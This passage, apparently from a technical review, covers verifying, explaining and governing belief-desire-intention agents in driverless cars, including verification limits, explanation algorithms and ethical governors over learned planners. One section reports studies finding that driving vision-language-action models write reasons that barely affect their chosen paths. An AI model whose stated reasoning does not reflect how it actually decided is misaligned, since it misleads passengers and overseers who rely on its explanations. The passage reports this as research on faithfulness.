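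*Towards Deriving Verification Properties* (Winikoff, 2019) offers a more systematic way to find cases. Engineers start with a general principle and use their knowledge of the domain and the system's design to work out how the system could violate it. For a car, the principle might be not to intimidate cyclists. An engineer who knows that spray bothers cyclists, and that the agent receives only the belief "the gap is sufficient", could ask whether that belief accounts for a wet road. The property to verify would then be that the agent never overtakes a cyclist on a wet road unless it believes it can leave a larger gap.

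Dennis suggests categories that such a set of cases should cover, including value trade-offs, privacy, breaking rules, and choices between people, animals and property. The set should also include very easy cases. Charisi and colleagues mention the "Cake or Death" problem, in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a cake. No philosopher would call this a dilemma, but a machine has no common sense to fall back on, and the smart home failed a question about as easy.

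People who didn't write the agent should help choose the scenarios and keep some of them from the developers, who could otherwise tune the agent to pass them. Little ready-made test material exists. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan find no agreed standards for comparing systems claimed to reason ethically. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) provides one validated scenario, with its rules, that other researchers can reuse.

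However good the set is, it tests decisions one at a time. It would miss a car that sacrifices the same value on every journey, which may be too often even if each sacrifice is defensible.

### Dilemmas with no agreed answer

A scenario needs an agreed answer before anyone can mark the agent right or wrong. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People disagree about this and similar cases, and Dennis and Fisher point out that slight changes in how a case is presented considerably change people's answers. In *Cake, death, and trolleys*, Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues argue that some dilemmas can still serve as benchmarks.

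One check is the *ethical Turing test*, which Charisi and colleagues describe. A machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. The test measures agreement with that particular ethicist, so a car could pass when compared with one ethicist and fail when compared with another who disagrees about swerving.

Testers can still check part of a disputed case, even if nobody knows which choice is right. The German ethics code, for example, forbids distinguishing between people by age. A tester can change a simulated pedestrian from a child to an adult, keep the position and speed the same, and check that the car makes the same choice.

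### When values change

An answer that people agree on in one place may be wrong in another. Charisi and colleagues warn that a product carries the ethics of the society that designed it into the societies that use it. Preferences also change over time. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that systems should keep revising preferences during use, within fixed limits set by law and safety. Designers would specify how the system learns and updates preferences instead of the preferences themselves. For example, a car would keep a fixed minimum passing distance but could change how much weight it gives to a smooth ride.

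If the designers can foresee the changes, they can check them in advance. In the smart-home work, Dennis and colleagues attach a condition to each set of values. At night, for example, being able to see stops counting as a benefit and waking the residents starts counting as a harm. The model checker tries every sequence of these conditions. If a user's edit to the values breaks a safety property, the checker returns a situation in which the agent would violate it.

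Learned preferences are harder to check because nobody knows in advance what they will be. Dennis and Fisher suggest that an agent could store what it learns as explicit rules or rankings, re-verify itself against standard scenarios, and warn people if a user's preferences conflict with standard ethics. They don't report building this. Charisi and colleagues describe a case in which children discover that driverless cars slow down for them and make a game of it. The delays annoy passengers, who may eventually get the safeguards disabled. If a car instead learned from its passengers to slow down less, re-verifying it against a standard scenario with a child beside the road should catch the change.

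Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, stresses that a proof about one version of a system doesn't carry over to the next, and that a system that changes before it is checked runs unchecked in the meantime. A car can avoid running unchecked by keeping its old preferences until the new ones pass. Re-checking all the properties of an agent as small as the junction agent would take one or two minutes on comparable hardware. That is acceptable in a parked car, but a larger agent could take much longer.

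Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, suggests using an ethical governor to reduce the work, because engineers don't have to prove it correct again whenever the agent learns something. The governor could enforce the minimum passing distance regardless of what preferences the car learned. Someone would still have to keep the standard scenarios up to date, or the check would treat a change in people's values as a fault.

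### Yampolskiy's limits on verification

Roman Yampolskiy, who with Umbrello proposed verified BDI agents for cars, has also argued, in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), that nobody can verify anything with complete certainty. His main reason is that a program that checks proofs may contain mistakes, so something else has to check that program, and so on. The chain typically ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody can verify. More checking makes a mistake less likely but never rules it out. Yampolskiy applies this to mathematics, software and AI, and adds that the more capable and general an agent is, the less likely it is that people can predict, control or verify it. He concedes that his own argument is only probably correct.

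Yampolskiy lists Rice's theorem as another obstacle. It shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Jilk uses the theorem to prove that no general procedure can tell whether an agent always follows a given set of rules.

Engineers can still check one small decision program despite Rice's theorem. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that the theorem concerns *arbitrary* systems. If a program always finishes and its input has L bits, a checker can in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs. Gumbau Mezquita, who develops Yampolskiy's idea into formal theorems, accepts that exhaustive search can settle the question for a fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long. AJPF completed such a search for the junction agent. For programs like that one, the main obstacle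 is state explosion rather than undecidability.

The regress applies to the junction agent because AJPF, the Java software it runs on, or the engineer who typed the formulas could be at fault. A second, independent checker would help find programming faults. If each checker missed one in 100, and their misses were unrelated, only one in 10,000 would get past both. But if the engineer gave both checkers the same wrong property, the second would not reveal the mistake.

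A complete search of the agent's states also doesn't check what its words refer to. Jilk criticises Fisher, Dennis and Webster's layered design for this reason, arguing that it verifies an agent's intentions but not its actions or their results. Even a rule like "never kill a human" needs a model of what counts as killing, and no list of ways to kill will be complete. Jilk is mainly concerned with general AI and accepts that such verification can be useful in a narrow, regulated domain. Driving is more regulated than most human activity, but it is not a very narrow domain. For example, a program with no belief about spray can soak every cyclist it passes and still meet its specification.

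Melo and colleagues' method also requires a function that determines whether each output is acceptable, and they consider defining it the main practical difficulty. Designers can write this function in one line for a house on fire, but for a car behind a cyclist in the rain, they first have to find out how much room the cyclist wants.

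## Explaining a decision by beliefs, goals and values

A passenger in that car may want to know why it stays behind the cyclist instead of overtaking. A BDI agent can answer using the beliefs and goals in its log. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes an algorithm that selects which of these belong in the explanation.

### From a log to an answer

Suppose the car is driving to a station. It could have taken a bypass but chose the main road, where it has caught up with a cyclist. Its log might contain these entries:

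```
08:14:02  goal      reach the station
08:14:02  beliefs   main road open; bypass open
08:14:02  plan      MAIN_ROAD chosen
                    BYPASS possible, but MAIN_ROAD preferred (shorter journey)
08:20:10  goal      deal with the cyclist ahead
08:20:10  beliefs   gap sufficient; oncoming lane not clear;
                    can keep 2 seconds behind
08:20:10  plan      FOLLOW chosen
                    OVERTAKE ruled out (needs a clear oncoming lane)
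08:20:11  action    ask the controllers to follow the cyclist
```

In *Why Bad Coffee?* (2021), Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues developed an algorithm that turns this kind of record into an answer to "why did you do that?" To make its explanations resemble the ones people give, they drew on Bertram Malle's research into how people explain their own behaviour. Malle distinguishes three kinds of reasons: desires, beliefs and *valuings*. A valuing is a positive or negative attitude towards an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. In the agent, a valuing becomes a preference for one plan over another, which designers can express by labelling plans with their effects on values.

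To explain an action, the algorithm works through the agent's tree of goals and plans. At each choice that led to the action, it collects the condition that made the chosen plan possible, the false conditions that ruled out other plans, and the agent's preference for the chosen plan over any others that were possible. It then adds the goals that the action served. It can also report that an earlier plan failed, or that one action prepared for another, as when a car changes lane in order to turn right.

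| Kind of reason | Why is the car following the cyclist? |
|---|---|
| Desire | It wants to take the main road to the station |
| Belief | The main road is open, and the car can keep 2 seconds behind |
| Belief | It can't overtake, because the oncoming lane isn't clear |
| Valuing | It preferred the main road to the bypass, which would take longer |

Most passengers would find some of this irrelevant. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shortens the answer by letting people ask why the agent did one thing *instead of* another. The algorithm leaves out reasons that apply equally to both. If the passenger asks why the car is following instead of overtaking, the explanation omits the choice of road and includes only the safe following distance and the oncoming traffic. Winikoff tested the algorithm on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The typical contrastive explanation stopped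 growing once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons.

If the oncoming lane had been clear, the car might still have stayed behind the cyclist, because its designers ranked the cyclist's comfort on a wet road above a shorter journey. The passenger would see the same behaviour, but the explanation would cite this valuing instead of the lack of a clear lane. A passenger who is late might accept that the car couldn't overtake, but object if it chose not to.

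The explanation can include that valuing only if the designers recorded it. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, 2026) computes explanations for agents written in Jason, a BDI language that runs the first plan whose condition holds. The method can report that an earlier plan's condition was false, but it gives a preference only when the program supplies one separately. The driverless taxi handles obstacles before icy roads because of the order of its code, so the explanation could not give a value as the reason.

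*AgentSpeaX* also adds a time to each reason. A car may brake hundreds of times on a journey, and the beliefs behind one stop don't explain another. In the worked example, a cleaning robot has to explain why it picked up rubbish at a particular moment, and the program returns eight time-stamped reasons. The team translated the robot's log by hand for this example. The method doesn't yet fully handle plans triggered by a new belief, such as a car's plan to stop when a light turns red.

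### Which explanations people prefer

None of the experiments on these BDI explanations involved driving. Winikoff and colleagues summarise the first, which used a story about an academic visiting a university who can get bad free coffee from a kitchen, good coffee from a colleague's office or very good but expensive coffee from a shop. The researchers divided 109 people recruited online into three groups, showed each group a different choice and asked everyone to rank five explanations of it.

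Of the five explanations, people preferred the one that combined beliefs with valuings and the one that made a specific comparison, such as "better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". Both did better than an explanation that gave the goal and the beliefs that enabled the action, the kind produced by an earlier method for BDI agents. A vague valuing, that this was the best coffee available, generally came last.

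The second experiment in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) used a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its owner a bus ticket. Including a valuing in an explanation multiplied by about eleven the odds that people would prefer it. Including beliefs roughly doubled the odds, and including desires raised them by 72%. Mentioning that one action prepared for another lowered the odds, but only the longest explanation mentioned this, so people may have disliked its length instead.

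These results suggest that a car should mention the values behind its choice, but they don't show that doing so makes people trust it more. Winikoff later tested that directly with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. The analysis covered 104 responses.

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who received none. When participants compared the two kinds of explanation for those same scenarios, they preferred the full ones. Designers therefore can't rely on people's stated preferences to find out which explanations work.

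Explanations may work differently in cars, because passengers can see the road and have more at stake. *When2Talk* (2026), a review of research on automated vehicles, reports that explaining why a car acts can improve understanding and trust compared with only describing the action. Responses also depend on timing, perceived risk and whether the explanation is correct.

### Explaining a conflict

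When another road user is involved, the car's own goals and beliefs are only part of the explanation. Rakow and colleagues propose two patterns based on their model of conflict. For the two cars that meet at a narrowing road, these might produce the following explanations:

- **Observed conflict:** The car tried to drive through without waiting because it believed the road was free, but the other car entered first and blocked it.
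- **Anticipated conflict:** The car intends to drive through, but it believes that the other driver also sees a free road, wants to go first and won't stop.

Rakow and colleagues expect these explanations to help developers find faults, help a person who is handed a decision by the car, and establish accountability afterwards. The second pattern is particularly useful to a remote assistant because it shows what the car has guessed about the other driver. If the assistant can see that the other car is signalling to turn into a driveway, they could correct the guess before the autonomous car acts on it. Rakow and colleagues don't test the patterns with people.

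Someone who disagrees with the car's decision may need more than one answer. In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren have the agent and the questioner reveal their versions of events step by step until they find where the versions differ. If the passenger saw an empty road and the car recorded an oncoming van, they differ over a belief and don't need to argue about the overtaking plan.

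### What passengers, investigators and regulators need

The same log can serve several people, but they need different things from it.

| Person | Typical question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Why aren't we overtaking? | One or two reasons, at a useful moment |
| Crash investigator | What did the car believe at 08:20:10, and was it true? | The complete log, with sensor recordings to compare it against |
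| Regulator | How often does the car put journey time ahead of cyclists' comfort? | Records of many decisions, and the preferences behind them |

Passengers have had the least attention. According to *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), most existing explanation methods target developers. In *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022), Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues note that an EU expert group asked for explanations of "relevant" functions but said little about which ones are relevant. They compare passengers to learner drivers, who don't have to study mechanical engineering to get a licence. Too much information could overwhelm people, and in an emergency there may be no time to explain anything. A continuous display of what the car has detected might then work better than an explanation of each decision.

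Passengers also start with different information. A sighted passenger can see the cyclist, but a blind passenger may know only that the car has slowed. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), based on interviews with blind and low-vision people, concludes that timely explanations and consistent behaviour are critical to keeping their confidence. For these passengers, "there is a cyclist ahead" may be the most useful part of the answer, although a contrastive explanation would probably leave it out.

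Investigators need the details that passengers don't, and the form of the explanation may matter for them too. Winikoff cites a study of automated vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve understanding but did make people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

The case for giving each person different information fits Umbrello and Yampolskiy's view that transparency is a means, not an end. The purposes they list include helping engineers improve the car, letting users anticipate what it will do, and tracing the cause of an accident. Making everything public would not necessarily achieve any of these, since people may not understand what they see. It would also put passengers' privacy at risk, and fully open source code could discourage companies from innovating, because they would lose control of what they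 had developed.

Designers can reduce the conflict with privacy by asking which data each purpose requires. A regulator counting how often the car puts journey time first doesn't need to know who was in it. The details that Rakow and colleagues want to log, such as spray and lighting, reveal little about passengers, but times and places could reveal where they live. An investigator may need all of this data, but only for the minutes around a crash.

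Trade secrecy is harder to settle because, if transparency is only a means to an end, a manufacturer can argue that protecting its software matters more. That argument is weaker for a BDI agent than for software whose reasons are scattered through its code, because the agent's log can show which beliefs and preferences led to one decision without revealing the rest of the program.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

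An explanation is *faithful* if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the action. An engineer can test this by changing a reason and checking whether the action changes. For example, if the engineer replays the log above with the oncoming lane clear, the agent can choose OVERTAKE. The explanation is faithful to the agent's choice because it comes from the same beliefs and conditions the agent used to choose.

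Some learned driving models also give reasons. These *vision-language-action models* use camera images to write a short explanation and produce a path for the car. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the explanations of four such models before the models produced their paths, and compared the effect with that of blanking out the cameras.

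In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path only about 3% as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16% as much, so the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning, but the effect was still at most 19%.

The team also checked whether each model's path ended on the side given in its explanation. Alpamayo-1.5's path did in 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. This measure is crude, since a car can move left around an obstacle and still end up further right where the road bends. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but changing the explanation had little effect on the path. An explanation can therefore describe an action correctly without being the reason for it.

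Other studies of these models support the same conclusion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the written reasoning from a model's training barely affected its planning, while removing information about the car's motion and route made its planning much worse. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) examined 200 driving samples and found that further training often improved a model's path even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a model to keep its observations, reasons and path consistent. Its faithfulness score was 4% and 18% higher than with two other training methods. They acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model could choose the path some other way and still produce matching reasons.

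A BDI agent avoids this problem only for the decisions it makes itself. Suppose the camera software mistakes a parked van for an oncoming one. The explanation that the oncoming lane isn't clear is faithful, because the agent acted on that belief, but false. Investigators can't tell from the log why the software made the mistake. Designers could record which sensor or person supplied each belief, so that investigators would know where to look next.

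Mistakes like this can affect how passengers judge the whole car. In a simulated driving study with 232 people, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, found that wrong explanations lowered people's ratings of the car's driving ability, even though the driving was identical. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which apparently describes the same experiment, reports that ratings fell further as the errors increased. Some loss of confidence is reasonable if the explanation comes from a BDI log, because the car acted on a false belief. But if separate software wrote the explanation, the car may have perceived the road correctly despite the wrong explanation.

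The log also doesn't cover decisions made by other programs. Suppose the oncoming lane clears, the agent requests an overtake, and a learned planner chooses a path that passes the cyclist at 1.5 metres when there was room for 2. The agent can explain why the car overtook, but if the cyclist asks why it came so close, the agent can't explain that, because the planner chose the distance. If the planner supplies a written reason, engineers would have to test whether that reason affected the path.

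## Using the agent with machine-learned driving software

Machine-learned software in driverless cars already recognises what is on the road, predicts what other people will do and proposes the car's path. A BDI agent would have to work with this software or replace part of it.

### How current driverless cars are built

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, radar and lidar (laser) data to identify objects. The slow part, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane past it is clear, the slow part can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Another component uses both outputs to predict other road users' movements and generate paths for the car. The full models are too big to run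 in a vehicle, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an independent layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is itself "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, so it is not simply a list of rules that a regulator could read.

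Tesla uses learned software for even more of the driving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, as a single neural network covering everything from the cameras to the controls, which engineers call an *end-to-end* design. The network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. According to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), its robotaxis run unsupervised in six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida but still have a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area.

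Wayve and Waabi are also developing end-to-end systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that it had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they didn't meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo itself, given its head start in testing and driving data.

Software for driverless lorries is closer in design to the BDI proposals. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that Aurora's software proposes many ways to drive, ranks them and follows the best one, repeating this many times a second. The ranking comes mainly from data on expert drivers, but engineers also add some fixed rules, such as not leaving the roadway. Torc, which also develops self-driving lorries, puts hand-written rules around its learned modules.

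None of these accounts mentions a BDI agent, and no driverless car in service is publicly known to use one. The companies publish only outlines of their software, so one of them could have something similar under another name. Aurora and Torc see a use for explicit rules, but a BDI agent also has goals and commits to plans.

The companies also don't need a BDI agent for their cars to drive well on average. Waymo reports that its cars have fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. But this average doesn't show that a car respects a particular rule or value. For example, Waymo's cars have continued to pass stopped school buses, even though a separate layer checks their paths against traffic law.

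### Learning values from drivers

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, argues that cars should learn values instead of having engineers write them down. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he thinks that cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and that training on human driving gives them values like people's. For example, a car may have to choose between driving through a large puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. In a post reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Elluswamy argues that this trade-off is hard to express in ordinary programming but straightforward for a person looking at the scene.

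This is a serious objection to BDI agents. A programmer could write a plan for driving round a puddle if the agent believes the oncoming lane will be clear for long enough. But the programmer would have to anticipate puddles, fallen branches, loose gravel and everything else a driver might avoid. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, makes a similar point about changing lanes on a freeway. Whether a small gap is big enough may depend on how close the exit is and whether a driver who slows slightly is making room.

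Driving data show what drivers do, which may not be what they or anyone else values. Urmson notes that people commonly roll through stop signs. If drivers in the data pass cyclists too closely, a network that copies them will do the same, and the cyclists' preferences won't appear in the data.

Developers can correct for this by choosing better examples and adding a second stage of training. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe one that rewards outcomes such as larger safety margins and smoother driving. Someone must then decide how much weight each outcome gets, as in the methods that score plans. But these weights affect the car only through its training, so an engineer who reads them still can't tell how much room the car will give a particular cyclist.

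A network may also learn to do the right thing for the wrong reason. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a driver who brakes for a red light just after the car in front does. The network may learn to respond to the brake lights instead of the traffic light, and then brake hard unnecessarily when the driver in front makes a mistake. In a BDI agent, an engineer can see which belief triggers the plan to stop.

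### Where researchers have added learning

The survey by Agiollo and Omicini covers 98 papers and shows which parts of BDI agents researchers have tried to implement with machine learning. Some papers appear in more than one row below.

| Part of the agent | Papers that use machine learning for it |
|---|---|
| Representing beliefs | 46 |
| Revising beliefs when information conflicts | 7 |
| Generating options to consider | 0 |
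| Filtering options into intentions | 3 |
| Generating, selecting or improving plans | 62 |

The survey's text gives a total of six papers for goals, but its table lists fifteen. The survey also includes many agents whose developers never called them BDI, because Agiollo and Omicini count any design they can map onto beliefs, desires and intentions. The figures therefore overstate how much work exists on BDI programs like those researchers have verified for cars. Only 38 of the 98 papers come with public code.

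Agiollo and Omicini think the empty and nearly empty rows reflect how hard it is to check a learned component's output. Those rows cover the steps where an agent decides which goals to pursue, so they matter a great deal for values.

### Learned perception that supplies beliefs

A car can make all its decisions with hand-written plans and use machine learning only to form beliefs. One system in the survey, by de Mello and colleagues, turns a neural network's output into a belief that helps determine which plans apply. Agiollo and Omicini found no ready-made tools for connecting advanced perception networks to popular BDI languages, so a carmaker would have to build its own.

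Converting a probability to a belief needs care. Suppose the network outputs a 96% probability that the oncoming lane is clear, and the designers have set the belief's threshold at 95%. The agent receives only "oncoming lane clear", just as it would at 99.9%. Agiollo and Omicini warn that neural networks can be overconfident. If the lane is actually clear in only 90% of the cases where this network outputs 96%, a vehicle will be coming in 100 of every 1,000 such cases instead of the expected 40.

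Agiollo and Omicini suggest giving the agent probabilistic beliefs or a logic that tolerates contradictions. Designers can get part of the benefit in an ordinary BDI language by using two beliefs, "oncoming lane clear" and "oncoming vehicle detected". If the camera software supplies the first and the radar supplies the second, the agent holds both. The overtaking plan can then require the first belief and the absence of the second.

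The AJPF proofs about the agent's decisions hold even when a neural network handles perception, because the proofs don't depend on how the agent gets its beliefs. Engineers still have to measure how often the network is wrong by testing it on recorded drives, in simulation and on real roads.

The agent could also help the perception software. Agiollo and Omicini propose *goal-driven* sensing, in which the agent's current goals determine what the sensors focus on. An agent considering an overtake could have the cameras examine the oncoming lane further ahead to get better evidence for the belief that matters most to that decision.

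### Learning which plans to use

Learning inside the agent is safest when it only helps the agent choose among existing plans. Several systems in the survey predict whether a plan will succeed using *decision trees*, which sort cases by a series of simple questions. A car could learn this way that COAST_TO_LINE works well at one junction but makes vehicles behind it brake suddenly at another.

Engineers can verify such an agent without examining what it has learned. At each choice, they have the model checker explore every plan whose condition is met, not only the one the agent currently prefers. If a safety property holds for all these plans, no later change in the agent's preferences can violate it. A liveness property might still fail, because the agent could learn to follow cyclists and never overtake. The check also doesn't show that the agent's learned preferences match the values its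 designers wanted.

An agent that improves its own plans is harder to verify. Stringer and colleagues propose an agent that keeps a description of what each of its actions requires and achieves. If an action repeatedly fails, the agent can learn a new description, and an automated planner repairs the plans that use it. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 39 metres to stop gently with a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. If worn brakes reduce the deceleration to 2, it needs 48 metres. At 45 metres from a red light, the agent would then wrongly believe that the car can stop gently before the line, and the new description would correct this belief.

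AJPF can check the repaired plans, but Stringer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet directly verify the learning algorithm. They also warn that their design may not suit systems that can't safely learn from failure, for which a controlled stop may be better. The warning applies to this car, which might run a red light before detecting that its brakes are worn.

Letting the agent generate entirely new plans gives it the most flexibility but invalidates the most proofs about its behavior. Of the 62 planning papers in the survey, 51 take this approach. A car stuck behind a broken-down van might have time to re-verify the agent before using a new plan, but a moving car usually would not.

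Designers could add a program that rejects any new plan that includes an overtake without first testing the gap and the oncoming lane. This check would be fast because it needs only the text of the plan, but it wouldn't show how the plan interacts with the others.

### Language models

Of the 98 surveyed papers, 50 use large language models. Many of the agents in these papers store their beliefs and plans as ordinary text or leave them implicit in the model, and AJPF can't check plans in either form. Only a few agents write their plans in a formal notation.

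Few of the results concern driving. One is the model that turns a user's request into weights for the car's planner. Another is CoDrivingLLM, a 2025 system in the survey, in which vehicles share their intentions and a language model negotiates when these conflict. Waymo's cars use a vision-language model for hints about unusual scenes, such as what a police officer's hand signals mean. Waymo finds such models too slow for real-time control and not good enough at judging space by themselves. A BDI agent could receive the same kind of hint as a belief, such as "the officer is telling us to stop", and respond with a verified plan.

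Language models can also turn what a person says into a goal. Two systems from 2025 in the survey, by Frering and colleagues and by Gatti and colleagues, do this and then find a plan for the goal using purely symbolic methods. Neither is a driving system, but the method would suit a passenger's request to get out near the side entrance. Because the model would only supply the goal, it couldn't add an unsafe manoeuvre to the car's plans, though it might misunderstand the passenger.

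*ValuePlanner*, the system in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, has a language model weigh values in a simulated home. It is not a BDI program, but it separates decisions from actions in a similar way:

1. The model receives a weight for each of seven values, such as achievement and looking after the home, and proposes a series of goals.
2. A second use of the model criticises the proposal, and the first revises it.
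3. A conventional planning program searches for actions that would achieve each goal. If none exist, it has proved that the goal is unreachable in its description of the house, and the model must try again.
4. After each success, the model reconsiders the remaining goals.

In ten scenarios, ValuePlanner achieved an average value gain of 17.08, against 7.60 to 11.91 for four other methods. Without the critic it achieved 12.42, so most of its advantage came from the second step. But it followed the assigned order of its values no more closely than the other methods did, scoring 0.80 against 0.75 to 0.81. A language model calculated both measures, although the value scores agreed well with people's judgements in a small study.

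The planning program can show that ValuePlanner's goals are achievable, but not that they are good. In a car, a similar program would find a way past the cyclist whether or not the car ought to overtake. Designers who use a language model to weigh values in a car therefore need limits that the model can't change. They also can't rely on the model's written reasons to show how it made a choice, because such reasons had little effect on the paths of some driving models.

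### A BDI governor over a learned planner

A company whose learned planner already drives well may want to keep it. The company could add a BDI agent as an ethical governor, which rejects or reorders the paths that the planner proposes.

Suppose the car is behind a cyclist, a van is approaching in the other lane, and the planner proposes three paths. The top-ranked path crosses the centre line and passes the cyclist at 1.2 metres. The second also crosses the line but leaves 2 metres, and the third stays behind the cyclist. Other software labels each path with the rules it would break. The governor rejects the first two paths because they cross the line while the van is approaching, and the first also passes too close to the cyclist. It accepts the third.

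The main property to prove is

□(A release_path → ¬B path_breaks_rule)

The governor never releases a path that it believes would break a rule. AJPF can prove this while assuming that the planner, like the sensors, might send anything, so the proof still holds after the company retrains the planner.

The proof doesn't cover the software that labels the paths, and it doesn't guarantee that at least one proposed path is acceptable. If every path breaks a rule, the governor needs a fallback, such as a gentle stop. If stopping is also dangerous, the governor could use ranked principles to find the least serious violation.

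Speed may also be a problem. A query to RoTRA, the program that advises cars on the Highway Code, took about a millisecond. If the planner proposed 100 paths ten times a second, checking them all would use all the available time. The governor could save time by checking the paths in the planner's order and stopping at the first acceptable one. It would then enforce the rules, but the planner would decide which lawful path to take and how much room beyond the minimum to give the cyclist.

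Whether a governor is possible depends on what information the learned software provides. Bagnell notes that engineers can write a rule against leaving the roadway only if the system has a meaningful representation of "roadway". Waymo has its model output descriptions of objects and road features for this kind of check, along with internal codes that people can't read. If an end-to-end network outputs only steering and acceleration, the governor would need its own perception software.

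### Values in the motion planner

Some researchers put values directly into the calculation of the car's speed or path. Sarah Thornton and colleagues did this in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2018) for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing that it can't fully see. They used value sensitive design to connect values such as safety, legality and mobility to the car's speed control.

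They modelled the problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a mathematical description of a series of decisions whose results are uncertain and depend on facts the car can't observe directly. The designers assign rewards or penalties to outcomes, and an algorithm computes the acceleration with the best expected total. A "belief" in a POMDP is a probability, unlike a belief in a BDI program, which is a statement that the agent either holds or doesn't.

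In a simplified example with invented figures, there is a 10% chance that a parked van hides someone about to cross. Slowing down costs 2 points, and carrying on costs 50 if someone steps out. The expected cost of carrying on is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the car slows. As it approaches, its view improves enough to reveal 70% of the people who might be there, but it sees nobody. The chance that someone is still hidden falls to

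(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2%

Carrying on now has an expected cost of 1.6, so the car stops slowing.

If the car has only two choices, a BDI agent could make the same choice as the POMDP by adding the belief "someone may be hidden" whenever the probability exceeds 4%. The POMDP is more useful when the car can choose from many speeds, because it can slow the car slightly for a small risk and sharply for a large one. It can also account for the extra time to see that the car gains by slowing down now.

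The policy is harder to inspect than a plan. With 20 positions, 20 speeds and 20 levels of probability, it would contain 8,000 accelerations. A program could search them for violations of a rule, but the policy doesn't include the reason for any of them. The costs are easier to read, and changing the 50 to 100 would make the car keep slowing when the probability is 3.2%. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* argues that people should question engineers about choices like these instead of debating trolley problems.

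*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Katherine Evans and colleagues, 2020) sets out Ethical Valence Theory, which focuses on whose safety the car should protect. In this theory, every road user has a claim on the car's behaviour, and the strength of that claim is the person's *valence*. The car estimates how badly each action could injure each person, and a "moral profile" determines how it balances the claims. Under one profile, the car favours the person with the strongest claim unless that would seriously injure the passenger.

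This method can distinguish a bruise from a fatal injury, which the ranked principles for aircraft could not. Its developers illustrate it with constructed dilemmas, which are weaker evidence than a large set of simulated journeys would be. The valences are also contentious, and they would conflict with the German ethics code if they depended on age. In *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, a Stanford HAI interview about such dilemmas, the interviewee calls the idea of a car deciding whose life is more valuable "deeply flawed".

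Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, which they published in final form in 2023, distributes risk without ranking people. It combines several principles, including reducing the total risk, protecting whoever is worst off and treating people equally. These can favour different paths, as in this simplified example with risks in chances of injury per million passes:

| | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Total | Highest risk | Difference |
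|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path close to the cyclist | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Path further out | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The closer path is better for reducing the total, while the path further out is better under the other two principles. If the planner adds the last three columns, the path further out wins with the lower score, 9 against 12. If the planner multiplies the total by five before adding, the closer path wins, 32 against 33.

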